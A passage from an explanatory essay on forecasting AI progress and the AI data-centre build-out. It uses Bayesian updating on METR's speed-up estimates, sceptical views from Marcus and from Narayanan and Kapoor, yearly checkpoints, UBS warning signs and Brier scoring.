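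Researchers also disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods suffice and 26% thought they might. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median shows neither.

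A forecast's conditions need the same care as its definitions. Suppose a forecaster accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, but only a 10% chance if there is a slowdown, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 48%. The AI Futures Project calls for a pause, and its forecast won't apply if it persuades companies or governments to adopt one.

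#### How far METR's report should move a forecast

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the most aggressive of three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's report implies a factor of 1.7. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures that match this value, which gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher.

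This treats an uncertain measurement as if it were exact, although METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR's method would produce such a high estimate 80% of the time if the true factor were 1.7 or more, and 15% of the time if it were lower. The probability of a factor that high would then rise only from 4% to 18%. The forecaster has to conclude either that METR's estimate is probably too high or that the original 4% was badly wrong. The authors believe their model was wrong, which is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to rely on a filtered version of the same model to predict an exact month.

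Their simpler methods mostly give the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. The latest date comes from Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and question framing, so this method deserves less weight.

The August forecast used a similar method for the automated coder, and its date is sensitive to the estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that a coder able to replace them would correspond to a speedup of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the coder would arrive in spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the gain would start at 0.2 and the coder would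 arrive in spring 2029.

### The case for slower change

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, argues that language models learn patterns in text without building a reliable picture of the world. He says they therefore fail unpredictably on problems unlike their training data, and that more data and chips won't fully fix this. He thinks progress will require combining language models with explicit rules and logic. He made much of this case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Models have improved enormously since then, which counts against the title, but his view that they need explicit rules and logic has held up better. For example, the Riemann proof consists of more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets ordinary logical software check every step.

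If Marcus is right, AI will stay unreliable at research whose results software can't check. That would be a reason to use the sceptic's ratio of 1.5 for the researcher's capability. His argument matters less for the build-out, because companies can use data centres to run models that are useful but unreliable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them and the adoption of those products, and each stage has its own delays. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to test it on its own patients, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model would do little to speed that up. They also think benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness. For these reasons, they expect AI to transform the economy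 over decades, as electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the return, because customers have to change how they work before they will pay much more. A UBS report in October found little clear evidence that AI has raised overall productivity, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*. The argument is weaker for the automated researcher, which OpenAI could use without finding customers. A forecaster who accepts the argument should therefore lower the probability of the return and leave the probability of the researcher mostly unchanged.

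### Yearly checkpoints

A forecaster who decides in advance what would count as good or bad news is less likely to explain away a disappointment. The table gives values to look for at the end of each year. A result at or above the first value raises the probability of reaching the goal, a result below the second lowers it, and anything in between changes it little.

| End of | Capacity running for OpenAI | 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | Data-centre owners' AI revenue that year |
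|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 GW / 1.5 GW | 15 hours / 9 hours | $0.60 trillion / $0.48 trillion |
| 2028 | 6 GW / 3 GW | 80 hours / 29 hours | $1.0 trillion / $0.65 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 GW / 5 GW | 167 hours / 95 hours | $1.7 trillion / $0.9 trillion |
| 2030 | 9.5 GW / 7 GW | An outside trial accepts 10 of 40 projects / no outside trial yet | $3.0 trillion / $1.2 trillion |
| 2031 | 10 GW decides | 20 of 40 projects decides | About $6.7 trillion in total for 2026–2030 decides |

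The capacity values are judgements around FutureSearch's forecast of 2.2 gigawatts for the end of 2027. The time horizons start from October's 2.2 hours. Their upper values double every five months and their lower values every seven, except that the upper value for 2029 is a working month. The upper revenue values grow by 71% a year, the rate needed for a 12% return, and the lower ones by Gartner's 37%. If companies spend less than they plan, the required revenue should also fall.

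How far to revise the probability also depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose 40% of successful build-outs would have at least 3 gigawatts running at the end of 2027, compared with 20% of failures, while 20% of successes and 40% of failures would have less than 1.5 gigawatts. A result of at least 3 gigawatts then doubles the odds of success from 1.5 to 3, raising the probability from 60% to 75%. A result below 1.5 gigawatts halves the odds, lowering the probability from 60% to 43%. The ratios should be larger at later checkpoints, since a build-out with 9.5 gigawatts running at the end of 2030 has almost succeeded.

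With these numbers, the forecaster has a 32% chance of a good result, a 28% chance of a bad one and a 40% chance of one in between. The average of the three later probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.32 × 75% + 0.28 × 43% + 0.40 × 60% = 60%, the same as today's probability. This must be true of any consistent forecast, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident next year, on average, should be more confident now.

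A long run of revisions in one direction is a warning sign that a forecaster is revising too slowly. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner, and he has since moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He described himself as "updating nearer and nearer". Several surprises in a row could justify this, but if he already expects to move the date earlier again, he should do so now. He also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI seriously, so his dates may not be pure forecasts.

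#### The warning signs UBS lists

UBS still expects AI spending to grow. According to Asianet Newsable, it would see signs of a turning point if AI companies' revenue growth slowed meaningfully, customers used less of the available cloud capacity, or cheaper AI failed to attract enough extra use to fill new data centres. UBS would also reconsider its spending forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for computing power, larger investments stopped producing comparable gains in capability, or worse financial conditions made the largest companies less willing to invest.

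UBS gives no thresholds in these reports, so a forecaster has to supply them. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. Some slowdown from eightfold is inevitable. Growth below 71% a year while data-centre spending is still rising would be a bad sign for the return, because these companies should be the fastest-growing customers. The cloud companies showed no such weakness in the third quarter of 2026, when growth rose from 43% to 48% at Microsoft's Azure and from 47% to 62% at Oracle.

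The end of 2028 is a natural date for checking the finances. According to UBS, as reported by The Tribune, investors expect the big technology companies to go back to generating more cash than they spend by then. If they don't, the estimated probabilities of both the build-out and the return should fall.

The same evidence can raise the probability of one goal and lower that of another. Algorithms that need much less computing power would make it less likely that OpenAI needs 10 gigawatts, but more likely that it builds an automated researcher. They could also leave owners with chips that nobody wants to rent. Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027* lists shortages of power and data centres among the risks. These shortages would delay the build-out but could keep prices high for owners who already have capacity.

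### Scoring the forecasts

Once questions close, the Brier score measures how close the forecasts were to the outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose OpenAI completes its 10 gigawatts, but nobody's test confirms an automated researcher and owners earn less than 12%. The pooled forecasts of 60%, 37% and 17% then score

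((0.60 − 1)² + (0.37 − 0)² + (0.17 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.11

The sceptic and the optimist would both do worse than the pool in this case, but not in the other two cases below.

| What happens | Sceptic | Optimist | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the build-out succeeds | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| All three succeed | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| None succeeds | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.24, since 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Exaggerating to 80% would worsen it to 0.28. The Forecasting Research Institute also uses a version called the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100%, with coin-flip forecasts at 50% and perfect foresight at 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the conversion doesn't change how forecasters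 rank.

Three questions are far too few to show who forecasts well, especially when all three depend on demand for AI. Forecasters can add evidence by also giving a probability for each yearly checkpoint, such as a 32% chance of at least 3 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Four years of checkpoints for three goals add 12 scored forecasts, and the first three results arrive four years before the main questions close.
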